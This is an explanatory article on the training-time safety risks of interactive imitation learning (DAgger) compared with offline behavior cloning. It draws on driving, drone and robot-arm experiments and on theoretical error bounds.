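# Safety risks of running a partly trained policy in interactive imitation learning, compared with offline behavior cloning

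## How do behavior cloning and interactive imitation learning work?

In imitation learning, a controller learns a task by copying an expert that can already perform it. Engineers use it when control rules are too hard to write by hand, or when a good controller exists but is too slow or too expensive to install in every machine. In *behavior cloning*, the learner trains on a fixed record of what the expert did and does not act until training is over. In *interactive imitation learning*, the learner acts during training, alone or sharing control, and the expert labels or corrects the situations it reaches. Interactive training deliberately exposes the learner to the results of its own mistakes, and on a physical machine those mistakes can break things or hurt people.

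### A car that must stay in its lane

For a car that must stay between two painted lines, the *state* is everything about the car and the road that affects what happens next, including the car's position between the lines, its heading and speed, the curve ahead, and the grip of the tires. The controller rarely has access to the full state. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and the wheel speeds, and returns an *action*, here a steering angle and a throttle setting. The *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. In current work it is most often a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

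A *rollout* is one run of a policy on the system, real or simulated, and its *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions the policy makes during that run. If a policy drives a car for one minute and makes ten decisions a second, H = 600.

Comparing policies requires a *cost* for each decision. The simplest cost is 1 when the car is over a line and 0 otherwise. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a one-fifth-scale car to race around dirt tracks, with a cost that favored high speed as long as the car stayed on the track. A policy's expected performance, J(π), is the negative of its total cost per rollout, averaged over many rollouts, so higher is better. (Many papers use J for the cost itself, which flips the signs.) If π* is the expert and π̂ the learner, the *imitation gap* is J(π*) − J(π̂). With the 0-or-1 cost, if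 the expert is over the line in an average of 2 of the 600 decisions in a rollout and the learner in 14, the imitation gap is 12.

### Who the expert is, and why anyone copies an algorithm

The expert can be a human driver or another controller. Much of the research uses a model predictive controller, which contains a mathematical model of the vehicle. At every step, the controller uses this model to search for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over a short period ahead. It executes the first command, measures where the car is, and repeats the search from there.

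One reason to copy such a controller, even though it already works, is that the copy can run on cheaper hardware. The predictive controller in the dirt-track experiments relied on satellite positioning and inertial sensors that cost more than $6,000 in total, while the network that Pan and colleagues trained to copy it used a single camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than $500. The expensive sensors were needed only while the predictive controller was supplying examples.

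The other reason is computing time. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor rotates an arm to swing a hanging rod upright and balance it. The predictive controller could make only 1.4 decisions per second, far too few for a system that moves this fast, while the network that imitates it makes 1,000. The saving is sometimes much smaller. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) reports 5.3 microseconds per step for the imitator in voltage-tracking tests, against 7.2 for the controller it copies. Even there, the network can learn offline from a more finely tuned version of the controller that would be too slow to run live.

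### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to name the object in a photograph. The expert drives, and a logger stores M pairs, each consisting of an observation o and the action a that the expert took. Training then searches for the parameters θ that make the policy's outputs agree with the expert's as closely as possible across the log:

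θ* = arg min over θ of (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, π_θ(oⱼ))

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the policy's action differs more from the expert's. For a steering angle, the usual choice is the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's. For a choice among a few buttons, it is −ln π_θ(a | o), which is large when the policy gives the expert's button a low probability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a procedure in which the computer repeatedly takes a small random batch of pairs, computes which direction to move the parameters to reduce the loss, and moves them a small step that way. The car does not need to drive during this process.

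Squared loss can be a problem when the expert is an algorithm, such as a predictive controller, that finds different solutions from nearly identical states. For example, the controller might pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next. De Baecke and colleagues note that a network that minimizes squared error averages the two solutions and so follows neither. In this example, the averaged path leads straight into the obstacle.

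Even with clean data, behavior cloning can violate a basic assumption of supervised learning, that the cases a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training set. A photograph classifier can satisfy this assumption because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but a driving policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell's analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* centers on the fact that a learned policy helps determine the inputs on which it will have to perform.

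Suppose the cloned policy steers slightly too far left in a bend. Santana lists limited network capacity, finite data, sensor noise, control delays and inconsistent demonstrations as ordinary causes of such errors. The car is now closer to the line than the expert ever was. Few or no pairs in the log include this view of the road, so the policy's output is partly guesswork, and the next error is likely to be larger and to take the car even farther from the training data. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches is *distribution shift* (often called "covariate shift"), and the growth of small errors is *compounding error*. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the horizon.

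### The ALVINN van

Dean Pomerleau recognized this difficulty in early work on neural-network driving. In the late 1980s, at Carnegie Mellon University, he built a small network to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van. He trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 artificial road images with computed steering directions. It drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. He hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, but he saw that a network trained only on accurate driving would have no examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

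The later system learned from a human driver. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explained that a competent driver keeps to the center, so the training images never show the road from an off-center position, but the network will sometimes drift when it drives. To supply the missing examples, his software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each simulated position. He also kept a buffer of 200 road scenes, replacing 15 at a time, so that the network would not forget how to handle curves during a long straight. After about five minutes of human driving at about 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van on the roads he tried, at speeds up to the van's limit of 20 miles per hour.

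Image shifting works because a small sideways displacement changes the image in a simple way and the correction can be calculated. Few robots make errors this easy to simulate and correct. If a robot arm knocks over a cup, shifting the image can't reproduce the resulting scene, and the right response can't be calculated from geometry.

### DAgger

A more general way to find out which unfamiliar states a learner will reach is to let it act, and then ask the expert what to do in those states. Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), the standard interactive method, does this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

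1. The expert drives, and a logger stores each state together with the expert's action. These pairs form the dataset D.
2. Supervised learning on D produces a policy.
3. A new rollout begins under a mixture of expert and learner. At each decision the system executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
4. The expert supplies its own action for every state the rollout visited, including those in which the learner was driving.
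5. The new pairs join D, and the old ones stay.
6. Supervised learning on the whole of D produces the next policy, β goes down, and the procedure returns to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the experimenter keeps whichever policy performed best in validation. Each version along the way is an *intermediate policy*.

Step 4 is important because the action that moves the car can differ from the action recorded in the dataset D. If the learner steers left toward the verge and the expert would have steered right, the car goes left, but D records that state with the expert's action, steering right. The learner therefore collects examples of how to recover from the errors it tends to make.

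The first time step 2 runs, it produces a behavior-cloned policy. Ross and colleagues formally allow any starting policy, but they typically set β to 1 in the first round, so that only the expert drives and nobody has to specify an initial learner. Practitioners call starting interactive training from a cloned policy a *warm start*, and DAgger in its usual form includes one.

The paper gives two schedules for β in later rounds. In the first, β decays geometrically, with βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ in round i for some p below 1. In the second, β drops to zero right after the first round, so the learner has full control from then on. The paper reports that this second schedule often performs best. Its theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero. Suppose the car in its lane follows the gradual schedule with p = 0.5. In round 4, β is 1/8, and the learner makes an average of seven decisions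 between expert actions, which is less than a second of driving. In round 10, β is 1/512, and the average rises to 511 decisions, or about 51 seconds.

Accounts of β differ on how it works and what it is for. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) describes the original rule as a weighted average of the two actions, while Santana describes it as a random switch between them. The proofs in the original paper settle this in favor of the switch, since they calculate the probability that the learner acts at every step of a rollout. Santana presents the rule as a safety measure that lets the expert intervene when the learner's output is likely to be poor. Ross and colleagues instead explained that early policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy will never visit, so labels collected there are wasted. The original rule also can't time interventions, because it chooses who acts at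 random, with the same odds on an empty straight as a meter from a wall. More expert driving lowers the overall exposure to the learner's mistakes, but a poor learner action at a critical instant still goes through with probability 1 − β. Many later variants replace the random choice with a *gate*, a rule or person that decides whether the learner or the expert has control at a given moment.

Labels also take work to produce. An algorithmic expert must solve an optimization problem for each one. Human experts may struggle to label accurately after the fact. In off-road driving, for example, drivers rely on the immediate feel of the car, and they lose that information when they try to name the right steering angle from a single frame afterwards. Pan and colleagues, who describe this problem, warn that interactive training can do as badly as behavior cloning when human labels are inconsistent.

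### What the first experiments ran on

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person with a joystick demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from the screen image. They counted falls per lap. Behavior cloning did not improve as the expert supplied more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With one lap of training per round, the DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

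The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only image features. Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting free. DAgger policies reached that position during training, received expert labels for it and learned to escape. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each round and 2,980 when the learner had full control from the second round on, out of roughly 4,250 possible. The authors suggest that the expert's occasional actions may have freed a stuck Mario and so produced more varied data. In the handwriting task, where each guessed letter helps to predict the next, DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5 percent, from 83.6 percent with plain supervised training.

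These learners were very small by current standards, but the loop is still in use, and De Baecke and colleagues used DAgger as a point of comparison in 2026. The method has changed less than the settings in which it is used. In the early experiments, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track when it fell, Mario could die any number of times, and a misread letter harmed nobody. The experimenters could therefore choose a schedule for β by data quality alone, and could give full control to a policy that had seen one lap of driving.

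### Safety during training and safety afterwards

On a physical system, the rollouts that collect the data carry their own risk. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation". A system can be safe in one of these phases but not the other. *Training-time safety* is freedom from harm during data collection, while the safety of the finished policy concerns what happens after training.

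During data collection for behavior cloning, the expert has full *control authority*, meaning that the expert determines every action the machine executes. Training is therefore as safe as the expert's driving, and distribution shift poses no danger until the clone first drives alone. In DAgger, the partly trained policy drives during training, when the expert can still label its errors. DAgger's theoretical guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence but doesn't limit the damage the other intermediate policies can do. The kart policy never fell off the track after fifteen rounds, but earlier policies did, and a full-size car trained on the same schedule would have made their mistakes on a real road.

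## Why can it be dangerous to let a partly trained policy act?

Running a partly trained policy on a physical system is dangerous for four reasons. The learner has to reach bad states before the expert can label them. The theory behind the method doesn't limit how much harm is done during training. An expert who only supplies labels can't prevent a crash. And passing control back and forth between the learner and the expert can destabilize a machine that either would have kept stable alone.

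### Learning from mistakes requires making them

DAgger's new labels are most useful when they cover states the expert would not have reached, so the most informative rollouts are often those in which the learner makes mistakes. On a real machine, those mistakes may cause a collision or break a part.

Recent work on interactive methods still treats this as a problem. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), a learner may propose unsafe or even catastrophic actions, especially early in training, and *ASkDAgger* (2025) lists running an unfinished policy as one of DAgger's drawbacks. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) study a robot arm that must reach a lever in a cramped engine room. They note that collecting data where the policy fails puts the robot in unsafe conditions, and they run their experiments in simulators.

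An experiment with a drone flying among trees shows why the bad states are hard to avoid. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to train a controller for a real 420-gram quadrotor. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and a linear controller chose its left-right velocity from the camera image. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed the drone flying straight with trees off to the side. The learned controller sometimes flew directly at a tree and got closer than the pilot ever had. It then needed to make a hard turn, which the demonstrations did not include. To collect examples of hard turns, the experimenters had to let the learned controller fly at trees.

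The first flights were indoors, at 0.35 meters per second, among plastic trees in 11 fixed arrangements. In the arrangement with plotted flight paths, the policies from the first two rounds failed to get past the obstacles, and the third policy passed them all. After three rounds, the pilot no longer had to intervene in any arrangement. Outdoors, the drone flew at 1.5 meters per second through a dense forest with about one tree in every 3-by-3-meter patch. It failed to avoid trees more often after the second round than after the first, and improved only after the third. An experimenter therefore can't assume that each intermediate policy is safer than the one before it.

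The final forest policy flew an average of about 40 meters between failures of any kind, compared with about 80 meters for the pilot, who also had trouble with thin branches and foliage. Some of the remaining failures came from the camera's narrow field of view. In a sparser park, 29.3 percent of failures involved a tree outside the frame. Typically the drone turned away from one tree, saw another, turned back and hit the first one sideways. The controller had no memory of trees that had left the frame, so more labels of the same kind would not have fixed this.

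Ross and colleagues flew the drone on a light tether outdoors and let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing. DAgger requires labels on every state the current policy reaches, including those just before an impact, but a takeover ends the rollout before it gets there. They argue that the method's guarantee still holds as long as training can produce a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe. If it can't, the learner will eventually enter states that have no labels because the pilot intervened before the drone could reach them during training.

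How easily a mistake causes damage depends on the task. A car in a wide lane can drift half a meter and come back. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that pushes plugs into sockets, with a tolerance of 0.1 millimeters in simulation. Small deviations here can jam the parts or damage them through excessive force. A task's *recoverability* is the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In precision insertion, even an immediate takeover may be too late to prevent damage.

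### What DAgger's guarantee leaves out

DAgger has a mathematical guarantee, which makes it easy to assume that someone has already accounted for the errors made during training. The derivation shows otherwise. In the simplest case, the learner has full control after the first round. Let Lᵢ be the average disagreement between the policy used in round i and the expert, measured on the states which that policy itself reaches. Let ε be the lowest average disagreement that any single policy of the same type could have achieved on all the states visited in N rounds. Retraining on the whole dataset after each round is a "no-regret" procedure, which means that

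(1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ ≤ ε + γ,

where γ shrinks toward zero as N grows. The smallest number in a list is never larger than the average, so at least one policy in the sequence has a disagreement of at most ε + γ on its own states. From this, and given enough rounds, Ross and colleagues derive a limit on that policy's imitation gap:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε + a constant,

where H is the horizon and μ the recoverability. The gap grows in proportion to the horizon, while in the worst case for behavior cloning it grows with the horizon's square.

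The limit applies to the best policy in the sequence and to one drawn at random, because the proof depends only on the policies' average disagreement with the expert. The policy from a single round can be far worse. Over 20 rounds, an average disagreement of 0.02 could come from 19 perfect policies and one that disagrees with the expert 40 percent of the time. The experimenter would run that policy on the machine before discarding it at the end.

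Both sides of the limit are also expected values. Suppose the car from the previous section has an imitation gap of 12, counting one point for each decision made while it is over a line. The car might spend an extra 12 decisions, or a little more than a second, over the line in every rollout. It might also drive perfectly in 49 rollouts out of 50 and spend all 600 decisions of the fiftieth off the road. The imitation gap is the same in both cases. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the car will obey a constraint, such as staying off the sidewalk, in every rollout.

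The number of rounds matters too. The paper's proof requires the number of rounds, N, to grow with H² when each round has a limited number of rollouts. For a one-minute drive, H² is 360,000, before any constants. Its authors expected a sharper analysis to reduce this to roughly H. The drone team ran three rounds, far fewer than either figure. Gao and colleagues likewise note in their survey that the improved error bounds depend on assumptions about the learning procedure and the loss it can achieve, and don't guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

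A different objection, raised in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), is that a learner can agree with the expert almost everywhere and still perform badly. In the paper's example, a racing car reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy track full of obstacles. A poor initial policy takes the track, which counts as one error because the expert would have chosen the road. The car then does what the expert would do on the track, so its average disagreement with the expert is low even though it is in the wrong place.

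They also prove that DAgger can stay wrong forever. In the proof, the learner must choose between two fixed rules, "always left" and "always right", for a branching path with three decisions. The expert normally goes left each time. With a probability of up to one in four, however, a random slip at the first fork sends it to the right-hand side, where the expert's remaining labels are both "right". Training picks whichever direction has more labels. If the initial demonstrations include enough slips that "right" labels outnumber "left" ones, the learner starts out with "always right". Every later rollout then goes to the right-hand side and adds two labels for "right" and one for "left", so the learner never switches. Behavior cloning on the same problem settles on the better rule as demonstrations accumulate. At the highest slip rate, DAgger gets stuck one time in four if it starts from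 a single demonstration, but only one time in 256 if it starts from four. DAgger's guarantee can therefore fail, but a good supply of expert data at the start makes this very unlikely.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how far safety during training can differ from the safety of the finished policy. Suppose an experimenter runs five rounds of 20 rollouts each, and the chance that a rollout ends in failure falls from 10 percent in the first round to 5, 2, 1 and finally 0.5 percent. The expected number of failures during training is

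20 × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005) = 3.7.

Training is expected to produce 3.7 failures, three of them in the first two rounds, so adding more rounds at the end changes the total very little. If rollouts fail independently, the chance of getting through training without a failure is about 2 percent. The last policy fails only once in 200 runs, so it would take 740 runs to reach the same expected number of failures. A test of the finished policy would not show how often the earlier policies failed.

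### An expert who can only label

In DAgger with β = 0, the expert can supply labels but cannot take control. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that nobody can guarantee safety in this setup, because the learner may enter unfamiliar states and fail catastrophically while the observer has no direct control. They cite the drone experiment as their example, although the drone's pilot could take over in an emergency. Huang and colleagues (2026) also warn that asking experts for labels without giving them full control creates a safety risk on real robots.

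An algorithmic expert can also be powerless, because even an excellent answer may come too late to use. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to copy a predictive controller that plans 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. The controller was too slow to drive the car in real time, so it ran alongside the learner at a lower rate and labeled a sample of the learner's failures. Sun and colleagues therefore had a second, faster controller execute the learner's plans, looking only half a second ahead to avoid immediate collisions.

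Lack of control also affects the labels, at least when people provide them. The drone's pilot gave labels by moving a joystick that had no effect on the drone. Choosing between left and right was easy, but without seeing the drone respond, the pilot found it hard to judge how far to turn and often turned too much. Ross and colleagues warn that performance can degrade quickly once a learner begins to copy such exaggerated turns. They added a line to the video that slid left or right with the joystick to show roughly where each input would send the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone suddenly swerved toward a tree, so the correction was attached to the wrong moment. To reduce this problem, the team replayed the video at a third of its real speed and collected the labels from the replay.

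Slow replay improves the labels because the expert gives them after the flight, with time to think. As Laskey and colleagues point out, this rules out DAgger's random mixing of expert and learner actions, since the expert's actions aren't available until the run is over. The experimenter therefore has to choose between giving the expert that time and giving the expert some influence over what the machine does.

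Laskey and colleagues tested how well people label states that a robot reaches on its own. They asked ten Berkeley students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. In human-centric sampling, the student operated the arm with a game controller for all 60 demonstrations. In robot-centric sampling, the DAgger approach, the student gave 20 demonstrations with the controller, then watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marked the correct movements with a mouse. The human-centric policies succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40 percent.

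In a follow-up test to find the cause, five of the students operated the arm again and then tried to reproduce their own commands through the labeling interface. The correlation between their original commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The robot's failed attempts also led to harder states, where it had to back up or change direction abruptly, and the DAgger policies made larger errors on held-out examples from their own data. This was a pilot study with one task and one labeling interface, so the 20-point difference is weak evidence about other robots. The poor match between labels and actions is more worrying, because the students were trying to reproduce their own commands.

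Random labeling errors would be less serious. In simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues corrupted the expert's labels at random with probability 0.3, and both methods still reached the expert's performance with enough data. However, the drone pilot's exaggerated turns all erred in the same direction, and more data doesn't average out such errors.

Data from the learner's own states can still be valuable. In the same grid worlds, with a perfect expert, DAgger clearly beat behavior cloning when the learner was a simple linear model and matched it when the learner was flexible enough to represent the expert. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a policy trained on 111,555 labels from the expert's own trajectories succeeded in 78.8 percent of trials. A policy trained with DAgger on the same number of labels, most of them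 from states the learner had reached, succeeded in 90.7 percent. That comparison varied where the labels came from, whereas the Berkeley study also varied how people produced them. The results suggest that the learner's states are worth labeling if the expert can label them accurately, which gives experimenters an incentive to accept the risk of letting a partly trained policy act.

When a coin toss decides whether the expert or the learner makes each decision, the learner can still control the car for several decisions in a row. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which proposes letting the human decide when to take over, used this form of DAgger as a baseline in a driving task. β, the probability that the expert acts, started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round. As an illustration, apply that schedule to a car that makes ten decisions a second. In round five,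 β is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the learner makes 56 percent of the decisions. The chance that it makes any five given decisions in a row is 0.56⁵, or about 5 percent. A one-minute rollout has 600 decisions, so on average it will contain about 14 separate stretches in which the learner drives for half a second or longer. At 20 meters per second, the car covers 10 meters in half a second. Santana describes the mixture as safer in early rounds because most actions come from the expert, but under this schedule the learner takes most of the actions by the fifth round.

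Sharing control with the learner can also change how the expert drives. In round five, control changes hands about five times a second, and more than half of the expert's commands have no effect. Kelly and colleagues argue that the expert perceives this as lag in the controls. People notice small delays and adapt to them, so the learner ends up copying someone who is compensating for lag. In simulation, the DAgger learner's rates of collision and of leaving the road became unstable in the later rounds, as β fell. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that perceived lag may have caused this by making the labels worse. The learner was also driving more in those rounds and reaching harder states, which could explain the instability too.

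Raising β gives the expert more control but yields fewer new states, and at β = 1 the method is behavior cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose a good value in advance for an arbitrary task, or that a satisfactory value always exists. Trying several values on a physical machine would expose it to the risks that the tuning is supposed to reduce.

### When two stable controllers take turns

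Even if the expert and the learner would each drive safely alone, switching control between them may be unsafe. Kelly and colleagues cite a control theory result that some ways of switching between two stable controllers make the system unstable.

Alternating between two controllers can make an error grow even when either one alone would remove it. Suppose that two numbers describe a car's error, its sideways offset x and its heading error y, in suitable units. The expert straightens the car at each step, but the old heading error carries the car sideways in the meantime, so (x, y) becomes (2y, 0). The learner steers back to the center but arrives at an angle, so (x, y) becomes (0, 2x). Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. For example, starting from (0, 1), the expert produces (2, 0) and then (0, 0). If the expert and learner alternate, the error instead runs through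 (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16), doubling at every step because each controller leaves the kind of error that the other doubles.

If a fair coin toss picks the controller at each step, instead of the two strictly alternating, the error in this example usually disappears after a few steps. But in one run out of 1,024, it has grown 1,024-fold after ten steps. Random switching can make such an instability so rare that it doesn't show up in a short trial. Real controllers are less extreme than these, and many pairs can switch freely without trouble, but testing the expert and the learner separately doesn't establish that they are safe together.

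A human expert's reactions can add to the danger. Kelly and colleagues point to aviation, where a pilot trying to steady an aircraft can set off a series of overcorrections, known as a pilot-induced oscillation. When an automatic system shares the controls, they write, pilots often notice that they have less control and respond more forcefully, so that human and machine work against each other. These claims come from the aviation and control literature they cite, and their own experiments didn't test them. Wang and Kantor also cite earlier work observing that constant switching causes oscillations, which make it hard for an expert to correct a robot.

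A single abrupt switch from the learner's motion to a person's correction can also cause trouble. Huang and colleagues note that it produces data unlike anything the learner generates on its own, which adds to the distribution shift that the correction was supposed to reduce. In their system, the robot stops when it detects a failure and lowers the stiffness of its arm to zero so that a person can guide the arm by hand. Software afterwards computes a smooth path between the two motions for training. This works for a plug held above a socket, but a car at speed or a drone in the air can't pause mid-maneuver while someone demonstrates the right one.

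### Where the risk is small

Many applications of interactive imitation learning are far less dangerous than a car on a public road. An experimenter can reasonably accept failures that do little damage, happen slowly or are easy to stop. The arm in the Berkeley study moved by at most one centimeter and 1.5 degrees per command and pushed small fiberboard blocks around a table, so a failed attempt did little more than waste time. The drone weighed less than half a kilogram. Huang and colleagues control their arm so that it behaves like a spring with a damper and gives way when it hits something unexpected. Running a learner only in a simulator removes most of the physical danger.

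The risk is greater when a vehicle can reach an obstacle before its supervisor can react. Suppose a supervisor needs one second to notice a mistake and react. The forest drone travels 1.5 meters in that time, about half the distance between trees. A car at 30 meters per second travels 30 meters, which was the average spacing between the parked cars in Kelly and colleagues' driving course. They tested on a full-size car, but the parked cars on its course existed only in software, and a safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout.

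Such precautions make it difficult to tell from these experiments how often unprotected training would cause harm. The drone paper gives the distance flown per failure but no count of crashes or damaged aircraft, so its figures can't be turned into a rate of damage or injury. Pan and colleagues wrote that a single poor decision by their dirt-track car could lead to weeks of repairs, but they gave this as a reason for caution and did not describe an accident. Their car also had a separate safety module that could override both the expert and the learner to prevent high-speed crashes.

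## How large can the errors of an offline clone become?

How badly a clone can do when it first drives alone depends on how fast its small errors grow. The expected loss can grow in proportion to the length of the drive or exponentially with it, depending on the assumptions. The growth rate depends heavily on whether the actions are discrete, like the buttons of a game controller, or continuous, like a steering angle.

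### The classical bound

Let L be the clone's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the chance that the clone would choose a different action from the expert at a randomly chosen moment of an expert rollout. Let R be the reward range, so that every rollout earns a total between 0 and R. The classical bound, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, is

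J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R·H·L,

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". A rollout contains H decisions, so the chance that the clone makes at least one mistake is at most H·L. In the worst case, that one mistake costs the entire reward, R.

Suppose the car from the earlier sections earns one point for every decision it makes inside the lines. In a one-minute drive, H and R are both 600. If the clone errs once in 10,000 decisions on the expert's states, the chance of a mistake during the drive is at most 6 percent, and the expected loss is at most 36 points. In a two-minute drive, the maximum chance of a mistake doubles to 12 percent and the reward at stake doubles to 1,200 points, so the limit on the expected loss rises to 144 points. Many mistakes will come late in the drive and cost fewer points, but accounting for this only halves the figures, and the loss still grows with the square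 of the horizon.

The bound grows with the square of H only when the car earns rewards at every step. If it earns only a single point for arriving, R stays at 1 however long the drive is, and the bound grows in proportion to H.

Ross and Bagnell used an example with only three states to prove that the inequality can't be improved in general. The worst case resembles a car that slides into a ditch and stays there.

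More demonstrations reduce L. If the expert supplies n complete rollouts and the learner chooses from a set Π containing |Π| policies, then with high probability L ≲ log|Π|/n. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so for them other measures of complexity replace the count. Longer rollouts don't lower this limit, because the decisions within a rollout depend on one another. For example, an extra hour on the same empty road may add thousands of pairs but very little information. Combining the two inequalities limits the clone's imitation gap to about R·H·log|Π|/n.

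### Recoverability

DAgger has a better bound when mistakes are cheap to correct. Let Q*(x, a) be the expected future reward if the machine takes action a in state x and the expert makes every decision after that. In these terms, recoverability is

μ = max over x, a and time step of [Q*(x, π*(x)) − Q*(x, a)],

or zero if no action is worse than the expert's. For a deterministic expert that belongs to Π, a suitable version of DAgger satisfies

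J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ μ·H·log|Π|/n,

where n now counts rollouts of the learner with expert labels. Suppose that on a wide road a wrong turn of the wheel costs at most five points before the expert has the car back in its lane. Then μ·H is 5 × 600 = 3,000, compared with R·H = 360,000 for the clone.

On a road beside a cliff, one wrong turn can lose all the remaining points. μ is then about 600, μ·H is about 360,000, and DAgger's advantage disappears. Because μ is defined as the maximum over all states and actions, a single cliff sets μ for the whole route. By this measure, interactive training helps least where mistakes are irreversible, which is also where a partly trained policy is most dangerous to run.

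### Cloning with logarithmic loss

For more than a decade, the comparison between H² and μH was the standard theoretical argument for interactive training. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the difference came from the way researchers had analyzed behavior cloning. Their version uses the logarithmic loss, −ln π(a | x), which is already common in practice. Their main result rests on these assumptions:

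- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state at the same time step.
- Π contains the expert's policy. Theorists call this realizability.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every time step, so log|Π| doesn't grow with H.
- The data are n independent, complete rollouts of the expert, under the conditions in which the clone will work.
- Training finds the policy in Π with the lowest total loss on those rollouts.
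- The total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and R.

The result then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon H affects this formula only through R. If rewards accrue at every step, R = H and the gap grows linearly with H, as it does for DAgger when μ is a small constant. If the only reward is a single point at the end, the gap doesn't grow with H. The formula holds even when mistakes are not recoverable.

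The proof avoids distribution shift by considering whole rollouts. Let p be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once in a rollout. Until the first departure, the clone and the expert take the same actions and so face the same states. This means p is the same whether the clone controls the rollout or only predicts actions while the expert controls it, so the expert's data are enough to estimate p. The imitation gap is at most R·p, because a rollout without a departure earns the same reward as the expert.

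The classical argument loses a factor of H by combining two worst cases that can't occur together. The error rate L is as large as p only if the clone is wrong throughout a few rollouts and right in all the others. The chance of a mistake is as large as H·L only if each affected rollout contains exactly one mistake.

Suppose the learner chooses among a million policies and picks one that matches the expert in all of 1,000 recorded drives. A policy that departs from the expert in a fraction p of drives passes this test with probability (1 − p)^1000. The chance that any of the million policies passes despite departing from the expert in at least 1.7 percent of drives is below 5 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the chosen clone therefore departs from the expert in at most 1.7 percent of new drives, and its expected loss in a one-minute drive is at most about 10 points. The classical bound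 is 0.017 times 360,000, or about 6,100 points, which is about ten times the most the car can lose.

This calculation counts mismatches, and Foster and colleagues prove that this works as well as logarithmic loss if the match is perfect. Counting is more fragile when the match is imperfect, because a small remaining error rate can again reduce performance by R·H times its size, whereas a small excess in the total logarithmic loss reduces it by only about R times its size.

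### Where interaction still helps

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any number of rollouts n and any horizon H, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or offline, has an expected gap of at least a constant times H/n. In this problem μ = 1, so mistakes are easy to correct. Therefore, when data is measured by the number of rollouts, no interactive method can improve on cloning across all problems that meet the assumptions. But *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) proves that interaction has an advantage when data is measured by the number of labeled states and mistakes are easy to correct.

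Interaction can still help in particular problems. If the policy has separate parameters for each time step, log|Π| grows with the horizon, and DAgger's bound is smaller than the clone's by a factor of μ/R, though few practical systems are built this way. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern. An offline learner needs a lot of data to copy the pattern, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the simple correction at the second.

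In another of their examples, one state reveals which of two policies the expert is following, but neither the expert nor DAgger ever visits it, so DAgger does no better than cloning. A method that deliberately steers to that state identifies the expert's policy after a few rollouts. On a physical machine, such a method would add to the risk during training because it would seek out unfamiliar states.

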